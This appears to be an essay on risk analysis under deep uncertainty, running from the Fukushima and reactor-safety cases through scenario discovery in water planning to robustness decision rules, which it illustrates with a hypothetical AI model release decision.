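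A rough expected-value calculation would have favoured adding some protection. A 6% chance of such an earthquake in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. The Japanese government later put the cost of the disaster at more than ¥20 trillion. If every such earthquake caused a loss of that size, the expected loss would be about ¥40 billion a year, while a seawall would have been a one-time cost of tens of billions of yen. Even if TEPCO had given the panel's view only a tenth of the weight, the expected loss would have been ¥4 billion a year, enough to justify a good deal of protection over the plant's remaining life.

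This was harder in 2008 than it looks in hindsight. Nobody had that estimate of the cost then, experts disagreed about the earthquake, and the panel had rated its own probability as fairly unreliable. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found that a seawall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real earthquake was much larger and the water came from a different direction. Watertight doors and generators on higher ground might have helped more, and their effectiveness would have depended less on the wave's exact height and direction.

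The original 3.1 metres was a poor input because it came from a few years of records on a coast where great tsunamis may be centuries apart. By 2008 TEPCO had a far better estimate, and the fault was then institutional. The company that would have to pay for stronger defences was also deciding whether the evidence was good enough to require them, and it kept the old figure while it waited for more evidence.

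### A reactor study that found the weak points

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is the best-known case in which this kind of calculation worked, although its main estimate was later rejected. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No commercial reactor of the type being studied had melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller failures.

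They used event trees, which start with a fault and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace the ways a system can fail. For one reactor, they estimated that it would lose outside power about 0.2 times a year. If that happened, the backup water supply for cooling would fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and there was a 20% chance that power would not return within about an hour. This gave:

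0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or 6 in a million per year

The team added up the important accident sequences and put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. The executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers and gave a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion.

The more useful results were about the causes of accidents. Rasmussen's team found that, at one of the two plants they studied, small leaks contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which safety engineers had worried about most. They also found that human error was the main contributor to the chance of failure in several safety systems. The team expected some readers to call for immediate changes to reactor designs, but thought that with risks this small "such actions may not be necessary".

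*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed the work of Rasmussen's team. The review panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated", and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. The panel was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team thought. The team had left sabotage out of the total because it had no convincing way to estimate its probability.

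Lewis and colleagues also criticised the regulators for paying too little attention to small leaks and human error, which the study had identified as important three years earlier. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method, especially to compare accident sequences.

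On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, causing a small leak of cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the agency's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident revived probabilistic risk assessment, whose reputation had seemed beyond repair. Official inquiries recommended using it more, and regulators came to use it to set priorities for research and inspections.

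One accident can't show whether the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year or its upper bound was closer to the truth. If American commercial reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 2% at the central estimate and 13% at the upper bound. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a defence of the study, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were 13 times too narrow.

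### The missing error

Houston's planners, TEPCO and Rasmussen's team had figures that were valid only if their models were roughly right, and they gave too little weight to the chance that the models were wrong. That chance can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose the calculated risk of a disaster is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Better data on pumps or rainfall will do little to correct an error in the model's structure.

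Multiplying the probabilities of several failures can greatly understate the risk of them all happening if they share a cause. Treating three meltdowns as independent, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, gives a 1 in 8 trillion chance of all three, but at Fukushima one tsunami caused three meltdowns. Analysts can include the shared causes they have thought of and widen their error bounds to allow for others, but nobody has a reliable way to decide by how much.

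Officials using the Hamlet Evaluation System needed a separate check on their goal, such as an assessment of whether South Vietnam's army could hold without American support. The system graded villages, but the regular armies would decide the war, so wider error bounds on the grades would not have corrected the choice of what to measure.

Rasmussen's study supports using uncertain numbers to rank dangers, as Murray and colleagues suggested for their cybercrime models. If an analyst overestimates every accident sequence tenfold, the total is wrong but the ranking stays the same. The regulators could have acted on small leaks without believing the estimate of 1 in 20,000. Rankings can still fail when the errors differ between dangers or when the list omits a danger, as it did sabotage.

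### The cases nobody remembers

We can't tell from these cases how often such rules fail, because people write about disasters far more than about uneventful years. Suppose 1,000 towns have accurate 100-year flood standards. In an average year, about ten of them will have a flood that exceeds the standard, and reporters will cover those ten and ignore the rest. They will also ignore a town that overestimated its risk and spent too much on flood walls.

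The success has the same problem. The blog post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* points out that the study made a huge number of small predictions, rather than a few that stood out. With so many accident sequences listed, a real accident was likely to resemble one of them. The study's emphasis on small leaks and human error is still impressive, because Lewis and his colleagues singled it out six months before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight.

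The cases also don't show that another method would have done better. A planner in Houston without flood probabilities would still have had to decide where people could build, and might have relied on memories of past floods, which cover even fewer years than the flood records. At Fukushima, the company's own modelling gave a better warning than the historical record it had used for the design. A fair comparison of the methods would have to follow many similar decisions made with and without probability estimates, including all those that turned out well.

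## How does scenario discovery work?

Houston's flood standard and Fukushima's first tsunami defences both began with an estimate of how high the water would rise. In a presentation on power planning, Lempert (2021) calls this approach "predict then act". Analysts first ask what future conditions will be, then which decision best suits those conditions, and only afterwards how much that decision depends on the forecast.

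In Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND in the early 2000s, planners start with a proposed plan and look for the futures in which it fails, before asking how likely any future is. They then only need to judge whether the conditions that make the plan fail are likely enough to be worth protecting against.

An RDM study usually goes through five steps:

1. The parties frame the decision. They list the uncertainties, the options, the relationships that connect both to the results, and the measures of success. For a city's water supply, future rainfall is an uncertainty and a new reservoir is an option. A model of rivers and pipes supplies the relationships, and the size of any shortage is a measure of success.
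2. Analysts simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties, such as 10% less rain, 20% more people and expensive imports.
3. They mark every future in which a plan misses its minimum standard.
4. They use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common. This step is scenario discovery.
5. The parties revise the options to deal with those conditions, and the analysts run the simulations again.

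The parties can stop when they accept the remaining failures, or when removing more of them would require giving up too much. They still need a rule for choosing among the options that are left.

Planners used scenarios long before computers could generate them. A well-told story about a drought can make a group think about a future it would rather ignore. But as the lecture notes *Scenario discovery* (2025) point out, people often see such stories as arbitrary or biased, and it is hard to know in advance which few will matter. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), the standard account of scenario discovery, addresses this by choosing the scenarios after running simulations. In their method, a scenario is a set of futures in which a particular plan tends to fail.

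### Peeling away the successes

Suppose analysts simulate a city's water plan in 1,000 futures that differ in six ways, including rainfall, population and the price of electricity. The city runs short of water in 200 of them. The city council needs a short rule that describes most of those 200 futures, because a list of them with six numbers each would be of little use.

Scenario discovery usually uses the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999 for finding unusual regions in any large data set. PRIM produces a "box", a set of upper or lower limits on some of the factors.

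PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures, 20% of which are failures. It then compares the results of cutting a thin slice off either end of each factor's range, such as the 5% of futures with the most rain or the 5% with the least. Six factors give 12 possible slices. If the 50 wettest futures contain one failure, removing them leaves 199 failures among 950 futures, or 20.9%. If the 50 futures with the slowest population growth contain four failures, removing them instead leaves 20.6%. In the simplest version, PRIM cuts the slice whose removal raises the share of failures most, and then compares 12 new slices of the smaller box.

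The analyst sets the size of the slices, and the method is called "patient" because each slice is small. Starting from 1,000 futures, 34 cuts of 5% leave about 175. An algorithm that halved the box each time would leave 125 after three cuts, but one bad early cut could discard a large group of failures.

PRIM records every box it passes through. According to Uncertain Futures, a website about planning methods, the analyst or the people making the decision then choose a box from a graph of the whole sequence. Next, PRIM puts slices back, a step called "pasting", to check whether any cuts were unnecessary, since later cuts can make an earlier one redundant.

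Suppose the chosen box contains 175 futures, 147 of them failures, and has four conditions: rainfall falls by more than 8%, the population grows by more than 15%, imports fall by more than 10%, and electricity is not extremely cheap. The fourth condition looks like an accident of the sample. Dropping it brings back five futures, three of them failures. The box now contains 180 futures, 150 of them failures, and the council has only three conditions to remember.

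### Choosing a box

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, density and interpretability. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, give formulas for the first two, which for the city's box work out as follows:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box = 150 ÷ 180 = 83%

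If the coverage is low, the plan often fails for reasons that the rule does not describe. If the density is low, the rule includes many futures in which the plan works. Here the density is 83% and the base rate is 20%, so failures are about four times as common in the box as across all futures.

Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use the rule. It has no agreed formula, so analysts usually count the boxes and the factors each one restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues cite the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's rule of thumb of no more than three or four regions, each based on two or three uncertainties.

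Improving one of these measures usually makes another worse. The city could choose a looser or a tighter box from the same sequence:

| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Loose | 300 | 180 | 90% | 60% |
| Chosen | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Tight | 100 | 95 | 48% | 95% |

Moving from the chosen box to the tight one removes 25 futures in which the plan worked and 55 in which it failed. A future inside the box is then more likely to be a failure, but the number of failures outside the box rises from 50 to 105.

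No general formula exists for making this trade (Bryant, 2009, *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*). The choice depends on what the city would do with the answer. If it has a cheap remedy, such as a campaign to save water, it may want high coverage and accept some false alarms. Before building an expensive reservoir to deal with one set of conditions, it would want to be confident that the plan fails under them. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which users preferred more accurate scenarios.

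The analysts can also look for a second box. They set aside the 180 futures in the first and run PRIM on the other 820, which include the remaining 50 failures. If a second box of 40 futures contains 30 failures, the two boxes together have a coverage of 90% and a density of 82%. But the council then has to understand two rules instead of one.

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), an algorithm that repeatedly splits the futures in two. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density, but it may need so many regions that the result is unusable. Policy analysts have generally found PRIM more useful for that reason.

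With enough factors, either algorithm may find a pattern that arose by chance. Bryant's software for PRIM tests whether each limit is statistically significant and whether the box can be reproduced. A more direct check is to simulate new futures and see whether the plan still fails in about 83% of those that fall in the box. The original density of 83% is likely to be a little too high, since PRIM chose the limits to fit the failures in the first set of simulations.

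Once the parties agree on a box, they may need much less agreement about probability. Suppose a failure would cost the city $600 million, and a $50 million reservoir would prevent every failure in the box. If the futures in the box are about equally likely, the expected loss under those conditions is 83% of $600 million, about $500 million. The reservoir is then worth building if the conditions have more than a 10% chance of occurring, so council members who put that chance at 20% and at 60% can both vote for it. This is the same break-even calculation as in an expected-value threshold, but it uses the probability of a dry future with a growing population and fewer imports, which is easier to discuss than the probability of "failure". If some members put that probability at 2%, the council still disagrees, and the box only helps members identify what they disagree about.

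### Water in the Inland Empire

The Inland Empire is a dry, fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. In the mid-2000s, its water agency served about 800,000 people and thought it might serve another 300,000 by 2025, according to a presentation by Lempert. It got 56% of its water from the ground, 32% from imports and 1% from recycling. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycling more than sixfold by 2025.

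The agency was confident that this would work if the climate stayed the same, but it had not considered climate change. Uncertain Futures reports that a standard probability analysis put the chance of a shortage over the next 25 years below 7%.

RAND researchers led by David Groves, including Lempert, held four workshops with the agency. They built a model that calculated the region's monthly supply and demand from 2005 to 2040, and checked it against weather records from 1980 to 2003. To estimate future weather, they worked with the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which combined projections from 21 climate models. Summers were virtually certain to be warmer by 2030, by between 0.1°C and 2°C. Winter rain and snow might increase by about 10%, but were more likely to decrease, by up to 20%. The centre turned these ranges into hundreds of possible weather sequences.

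Weather was one of eight uncertainties in the model. Others included how much climate change would reduce imports, how much rain would soak into the groundwater basin, how soon the recycling programme would reach its targets, and how much water new development would use. Eight uncertainties have 256 combinations even if each has only a high and a low value, so the researchers used statistical sampling to spread a limited number of runs across the possibilities.

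The plan worked well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, but could lead to serious shortages if it became drier. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the plan performed in 200 futures, all with declining precipitation. The researchers added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages, which they priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. They counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency would expect to pay if its assumptions held. In one future the total was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion from shortages.

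The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Scenario discovery identified three conditions that together made high costs likely: a large fall in precipitation, a large effect of climate change on imports, and any reduction in the water soaking into the groundwater basin. A box describes conditions in which failure is common, but the plan can also fail outside it. RAND's statement that the three conditions "must hold simultaneously" for large costs to be likely is therefore too strong. If each condition held independently in half the futures, all three would occur together in about 25 of the 200, and most of the failures would be outside the box.

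The researchers then tested eight ways of improving the plan. Four added new measures immediately and made no later changes. The other four also let the agency add measures later if its average reserves over five years fell below a set level.

Under the original plan, the agency could not change its 2005 decisions until 2040. Simply allowing it to update the plan in this way cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30. The later measures were using water more efficiently and capturing more storm water to refill the groundwater basin. Immediately adopting all the improvements removed almost all the failures.

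Knowing why the plan failed helped to explain which measures would work. Expanding a dry-year programme with the region's import supplier made temporary droughts less damaging, but did not help if precipitation kept declining, which was one of the three conditions. Capturing storm water and recycling more water for the groundwater basin increased supplies in most climates.

The agency was also lucky, because it expected many local measures to cost less than imported water. Acting early would therefore lower its bills as well as its risk, although it would take staff time and political capital that the model did not include. By the time RAND published its account, the agency had used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to its partners and to argue for the more aggressive measures. RAND does not credit the study with any particular new project.

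Early action looked good partly because all 200 futures were dry. The RAND team had also identified a wet scenario with successful recycling, in which the existing plan would produce more water than the region needed. Extra measures would add to that surplus, and a count of failures in dry futures leaves out this waste. The waste is less of a problem in the Inland Empire, where local water is cheap, than it would be for a city whose only option was an expensive reservoir.

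The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a much larger agency that supplies the Inland Empire's imported water, has also used related methods to stress-test its long-term plans since 2010. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an RDM analysis, completed in early 2020, of the district's 2015 plan.

### What the simulations leave out

The Inland Empire plan failed in 60% of the simulated futures. That is not a 60% chance of failure, because the researchers chose which futures to simulate. In the earlier example, the city's plan failed in 20% of futures. If the analysts had added 1,000 wet futures in which the plan always worked, the rate would have fallen to 10% without any change in the plan or the climate.

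Leaving futures out can do more damage than adding irrelevant ones. If the analysts had assumed that rainfall could fall by at most 8%, their simulations would have contained none of the 150 failures in the box, because all of them involve a larger fall, and the council would have seen a plan that almost always worked. Analysts can protect against this by making the ranges wider than anyone expects, since extra futures are easy to simulate. But if the ranges are absurdly wide, every plan fails somewhere, and the parties will again argue about which futures to take seriously.

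The conditions PRIM finds can also depend on how analysts define failure. If the limit had been 10% above the Inland Empire agency's expected cost instead of 20%, the plan would have failed whenever costs passed about $3.4 billion. More futures could then have counted as failures, and PRIM might have found different conditions. Analysts can repeat the process with several limits to see whether the same conditions keep appearing.

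PRIM also has trouble when one factor can make up for another. Suppose a plan fails whenever the percentage loss of rain and the percentage growth in demand add up to more than 30, and the simulations vary each one evenly from 0 to 30. On a graph of the two factors, the failures fill a triangle. PRIM can only draw boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the largest box containing only failures covers half of them. PRIM can cover more by including some successes or by adding more boxes.

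Ter Horst and colleagues tested a version of CART that can draw slanted boundaries, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. It did not outperform PRIM and ordinary CART. Slanted boundaries are also hard to explain. A council can discuss "rainfall falls by more than 8%", but it would struggle with a rule that adds 0.6 times economic growth to 1.2 times investment risk and subtracts 0.4 times the fuel price.

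A better algorithm cannot find a cause of failure that is missing from the model. Uncertain Futures lists earthquakes and court decisions among the threats to the Inland Empire's imports. If imports in a model fall only as the climate changes, even a million runs will not include an earthquake that cuts off the supply overnight. The plan would pass every run, and the number of runs might make people overconfident.

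Workshops can help, because people who run a water system may think of dangers the modellers missed. Analysts can also build a second model on different assumptions and see whether the plan fails under the same conditions. Both remedies require someone to have at least a rough idea of how the failure would happen. Water engineers usually have one, but AI developers lack one for some of the dangers that worry them most.

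## Which robustness criterion should choose between options?

Scenario discovery can show that one plan fails in dry futures and another wastes money in wet ones, but someone still has to choose between the plans. A robustness criterion is a rule for ranking options by how well they perform across many futures, without relying on a single agreed probability for each future. At least half a dozen such rules are well known, and they often rank the same options differently.

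### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a developer can release a new model to everyone, stage the release by starting with a small group of approved users, or hold the model back. Its analysts estimate what each option would be worth in three futures, in millions of dollars, after subtracting any harm:

| Option | Benign | Mixed | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 60 | −60 |
| Staged release | 55 | 45 | −10 |
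| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rule gives every future equal weight and picks the option with the highest average. It goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and the argument for it is that if we have no reason to think one future more likely than another, we should treat them as equally likely. If f(x, s) is the value of option x in future s, and there are n futures, the developer picks the option with the largest

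average = [f(x, s₁) + f(x, s₂) + … + f(x, sₙ)] ÷ n

This is an ordinary expected value in which every future has a probability of 1/n.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a much more cautious rule called maximin. The developer finds the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is best:

choose x to maximise: the minimum of f(x, s) over all futures s

*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates how cautious maximin is. You find some envelopes on your doorstep and may open only one. One contains either $201 or $202. Another contains one of six amounts, ranging from $2 to $500 million. Under maximin, you would choose the first envelope because it guarantees at least $201.

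Another statistician, Leonard Savage, published the idea behind minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the gap, in a given future, between an option's result and the best result any option could have had there:

regret of x in s = best result in s − f(x, s)

In the benign future, staged release earns 55 when full release would have earned 100, so its regret is 45. Its regret is 15 in the mixed future and 10 in the severe one, where holding back would have been best. The developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

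| Option | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 33.3 | −60 | 60 |
| Staged release | 30 | −10 | 45 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Equal weights pick full release, minimax regret picks staged release, and maximin picks holding back. The three rules used the same nine numbers.

### Setting the level of caution

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in the early 1950s that people could choose their own degree of optimism, a, between 0 and 1:

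score of x = a × best result of x + (1 − a) × worst result of x

The rule is maximin when a is 0 and maximax, which considers only the best result, when a is 1. The developer can't work out which a to use from the table. In the example, the developer holds the model back if a is below about 0.15, stages the release if a is between about 0.15 and 0.53, and releases the model fully if a is higher.

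Hurwicz's rule also uses only an option's best and worst results, so full release would get the same score if its value in the mixed future fell from 60 to −60. An option can even be the best in some future and still lose at every value of a, according to lecture notes from the University of Milan.

Satisficing means judging an option by how many futures it meets a minimum standard in. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who pointed out in the 1950s that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In the 1960s Martin Starr turned it into a rule for ranking options. In its usual form, with a minimum of m, the rule is:

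score of x = number of futures in which f(x, s) is at least m ÷ number of futures

The answer depends on the minimum:

| Minimum | Full release | Staged release | Holding back | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Staged release and holding back tie |
| 0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Holding back |
| 40 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Full and staged release tie |
| 50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Full release |

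Raising the minimum from 0 to 50 changes the selected option from the most cautious to the least cautious, and staged release never ranks first alone at any minimum. The rule also counts a small shortfall and a disaster equally, as one failure each.

Satisficing is easier to defend when the minimum comes from outside the analysis. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) recommends satisficing where there is a hard requirement, such as supplying enough water for a city. It suggests a regret rule if the main worry is overspending on reservoirs that nobody needs. It also advises more caution where failure would do more damage, which favours rules based on the worst futures.

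### Changing the list

Suppose someone on the developer's staff adds a catastrophic future in which full release is worth −1,000, staged release −300 and holding back 0.

| Option | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −225 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | −52.5 | −300 | 300 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Holding back is now the best option under all three rules, and also under Hurwicz's rule unless a is above about 0.85. Nobody has learned anything new about the model, so whoever chooses the list of futures can determine the result. But full release is still the best option under satisficing with a minimum of 50, because it now meets that standard in two of the four futures, while staged release meets it in one.

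Equal weighting can favor a different option even when no new extreme is added. Suppose the analysts split the severe future in the original three into a severe cyberattack and a severe biological attack, with the same values in each. The average for full release falls to 10 and the average for staged release falls to 20, so equal weighting now favors staged release. Maximin and minimax regret still favor the same options as before, because they depend only on extremes, which a duplicate doesn't change.

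Minimax regret is instead vulnerable to changes in the list of options. Suppose the developer considers publishing the model's weights, which would be worth 180 in the benign future, 20 in the mixed one and −400 in the severe one. The rule would not select this option, because its largest regret is 400. But adding it raises the best possible result in the benign future from 100 to 180, which increases the largest regret of staged release from 45 to 125 and that of full release from 60 to only 80. The rule now selects full release. If publishing the weights is a real possibility, the missed gain is arguably a real loss. But a developer could also add an option it never seriously considered, just to get the answer it wanted.

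The choice of which uncertainties to consider can change which option a decision rule recommends, as a climate policy example described by the EDHEC Climate Institute shows. Researchers compared a gradual increase in efforts to cut emissions with a steep one like Stern's. When they varied economic growth or the cost of cutting emissions, minimax, maximax and maximin all recommended the gradual path. When they allowed even a little uncertainty about the damage from warming, some of the rules recommended the steep one instead.

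### Comparisons on water systems

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared robustness criteria on a water supply problem in the Research Triangle, a growing region of North Carolina. Four utilities had to decide how high the risk of a shortage should be before they restricted water use or bought water from one another, and how much revenue to put into reserves and insurance. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, a set of slides by Reed and Herman (2016), lists the utilities' goals: reservoirs more than 20% full in over 99% of years, restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and losses below 5% of revenue even in the worst 1% of cases.

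The researchers tested two regret rules and two satisficing rules. The regret rules tended to agree with each other, but the choice of rule could significantly change which plan won. One satisficing rule counted the futures in which a plan met several standards at once. It was the only rule to pick a plan that met all the utilities' requirements, though it had an advantage because its standards came from the utilities. The result still shows that a plan can win under a reasonable definition of robustness and be unacceptable to the people who have to use it.

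McPhail and colleagues describe a 2016 study of Lake Como, in northern Italy, by Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti. The lake's operator stores snowmelt for farmers to use in summer, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the city of Como. Giuliani and Castelletti tested operating policies in 28 climate futures, using five decision rules (maximin, maximax, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and equal weights). They found that the results varied considerably with the rule, and that analysts who were wrong about which rule the operator used generally underestimated how well the system would perform.

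McPhail and colleagues then measured the disagreement on a larger scale. They used 19 policies for Lake Como, 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, and 11 flood plans in 3,000 futures for an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta. They applied ten rules, not including satisficing, and calculated how often any two rules put a pair of plans in the same order:

| Rules compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Dutch river: damage | Dutch river: deaths |
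|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Equal weights and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and maximin | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

The first three rows show much more agreement than you would expect from the developer's table. Most of the disagreements are in Adelaide, where many plans had a reliability of zero in the worst future, meaning that supply didn't meet demand in any year. Maximin ranked these plans as equal. McPhail and colleagues counted two rules as agreeing only if both preferred the same plan or both had a tie, so many of the disagreements in Adelaide were probably ties under maximin rather than reversals.

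Two rules can also agree on almost every pair of plans and still recommend different plans. The 11 Dutch plans form 55 pairs, so two rules that disagreed only about which of the top two plans was better would agree on 54 pairs, or 98%.

Rules that measured the shape of the results did worst. One, which measured how sharply a plan's results peaked, agreed with equal weights on only 9% of pairs in Adelaide. In a separate comparison of five rules, *How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) recommended using several together, so that people could see both the average of a plan's results and how much they vary.

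According to McPhail and colleagues, two rules are more likely to agree when the same plan performs best in every future. The developer's options don't fit that pattern, because full release is the best option in the benign and mixed futures and the worst in the severe one. The high agreement in most of the water cases is therefore little reason to expect the rules to agree for decisions like this one.

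### The info-gap dispute

Info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is for people who have a best guess but don't know how wrong it might be. Technion's *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), a set of lecture notes, uses the example of a beam. An engineer has an estimate of the load at each point along the beam. The engineer considers every load that stays within a distance h of the estimate, and increases h until one of those loads would break the beam. The largest safe h is the beam's robustness. For any decision,

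robustness of x = the largest h for which f(x, s) is at least m in every future s within h of the best guess

We can apply this to the developer's first table by treating the mixed future as the best guess. We place it at 0 on a scale of severity, with the benign future at −1 and the severe future at 1, and assume that values change in a straight line between them. The worst value within a distance h of the best guess is then 60 − 120h for full release and 45 − 55h for staged release. If the developer needs a value of at least 20, full release is robust up to an h of 0.33 and staged release up to 0.45, so staged release is more robust. If it needs at least 40, full release is robust up to 0.17 and staged release up to 0.09, so full release is more robust. Holding back never reaches either minimum.

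The mathematician Sniedovich proved that info-gap is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as "radically different" from existing theories. The proof treats the decision as a choice of both an option and a distance h. An imaginary opponent then picks the worst future within h, and the pair scores h if the option still meets the minimum and 0 if it doesn't. Maximin chooses the pair with the best worst-case score, which is the pair info-gap recommends.

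Defenders of info-gap reply that the two approaches differ in practice. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), they argue that a worst-case strategy "requires knowledge of a worst case", whereas info-gap is for situations where nobody knows the worst case. This doesn't refute the proof, which requires a worst case only within each distance h. But the defenders are right that someone using info-gap doesn't have to say in advance how bad things could get.

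Sniedovich's other objection matters more to a decision-maker. Info-gap starts at the best guess and stops at the first failure, so outcomes beyond that point don't affect the result. In the example with a minimum of 20, the search stops well before the severe future, so staged release would win whether it lost $300 million in a catastrophe or $300 billion. Under severe uncertainty, the best guess may be badly wrong, and the truth may lie in the region that the search never reached. A list of questions about the theory from Technion (2010) includes the worry that the best estimate is "sometimes a wild guess". McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison because it searches only locally and assumes that every uncertainty grows at the same rate.

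Defenders answer that nothing limits h in advance. The search continues until the option fails, and if that happens close to the best guess, the option's low robustness is a warning. This is a good answer for the beam if the engineer knows from experience that loads rarely differ from the estimate by more than 10%. But the developer has no such experience for judging whether 0.45 is a comfortable margin. If it says the truth is unlikely to be further from the best guess than that, it is making a claim about probability. Neither side has persuaded the other, and Sniedovich (2022) was still raising the same objections 15 years after his first article on them.

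### Are the probabilities only hidden?

Critics can also object that all these rules are meant to work without probabilities but bring them in through the choice of futures. This is clearly true of equal weights. When the developer's staff added the catastrophe as a fourth future, they gave it a 25% chance, whether or not anyone believed that.

Maximin uses no probabilities, but its choices can look strange to someone who uses them. In the original table, a developer that cared only about expected value would prefer holding back to staged release only if it thought the severe future was at least 82% likely. A defender of maximin can reply that the developer isn't trying to maximise expected value. The developer still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

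Studies of real rivers support the critics. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, examined the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to the water. They built one set of futures around recent history, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and one wide enough to cover the other three. The ranking of users by robustness changed from one set to another. In a later study of an imaginary lake, McPhail and colleagues found that different ways of generating futures changed the robustness scores but not the ranking of options, so the effect isn't universal.

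In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) tested the charge on flood defences along the Po River in Italy. They compared raising the levees, strengthening them and leaving them alone, and ran 4,500 simulations of a flood with a 1 in 500 chance each year. Nobody knew what water level would break a levee, so they first treated every level within two metres of the top as equally likely. They then tried 15 other beliefs about the levees' strength.

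They didn't need to run the simulations again for each belief. They gave each simulated flood a new weight:

weight = probability of its conditions under the new belief ÷ probability of its conditions in the original sample

Under a belief that weak levees are twice as likely as in the sample, each simulation with weak levees counts twice. Ciullo and colleagues ranked the measures by how likely they were to keep damage below a fixed limit. In one of the five flooded areas, strengthening the levees ranked first under the original assumption but not under any of the 15 beliefs. In two others, the choice between raising the levees and leaving them alone depended on the belief. In the last two, the best measure was the same under the original assumption and every belief.

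This method also answers the charge well, because it makes the hidden probabilities explicit. The developer can apply it to its four futures. Suppose the catastrophe has probability p, and the other three futures share the rest equally. Full release then has the highest expected value if p is below about 0.5%, staged release if p is between 0.5% and 9%, and holding back if p is above 9%. As with the city's reservoir, someone who puts p at 1% and someone who puts it at 5% can both support a staged release.

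Robustness criteria are useful for debate if the developer publishes the whole table, the reasons for including each future, and the points at which the answer changes. A developer that announces only that full release is "robust" tells the public less than one that publishes a rough probability.

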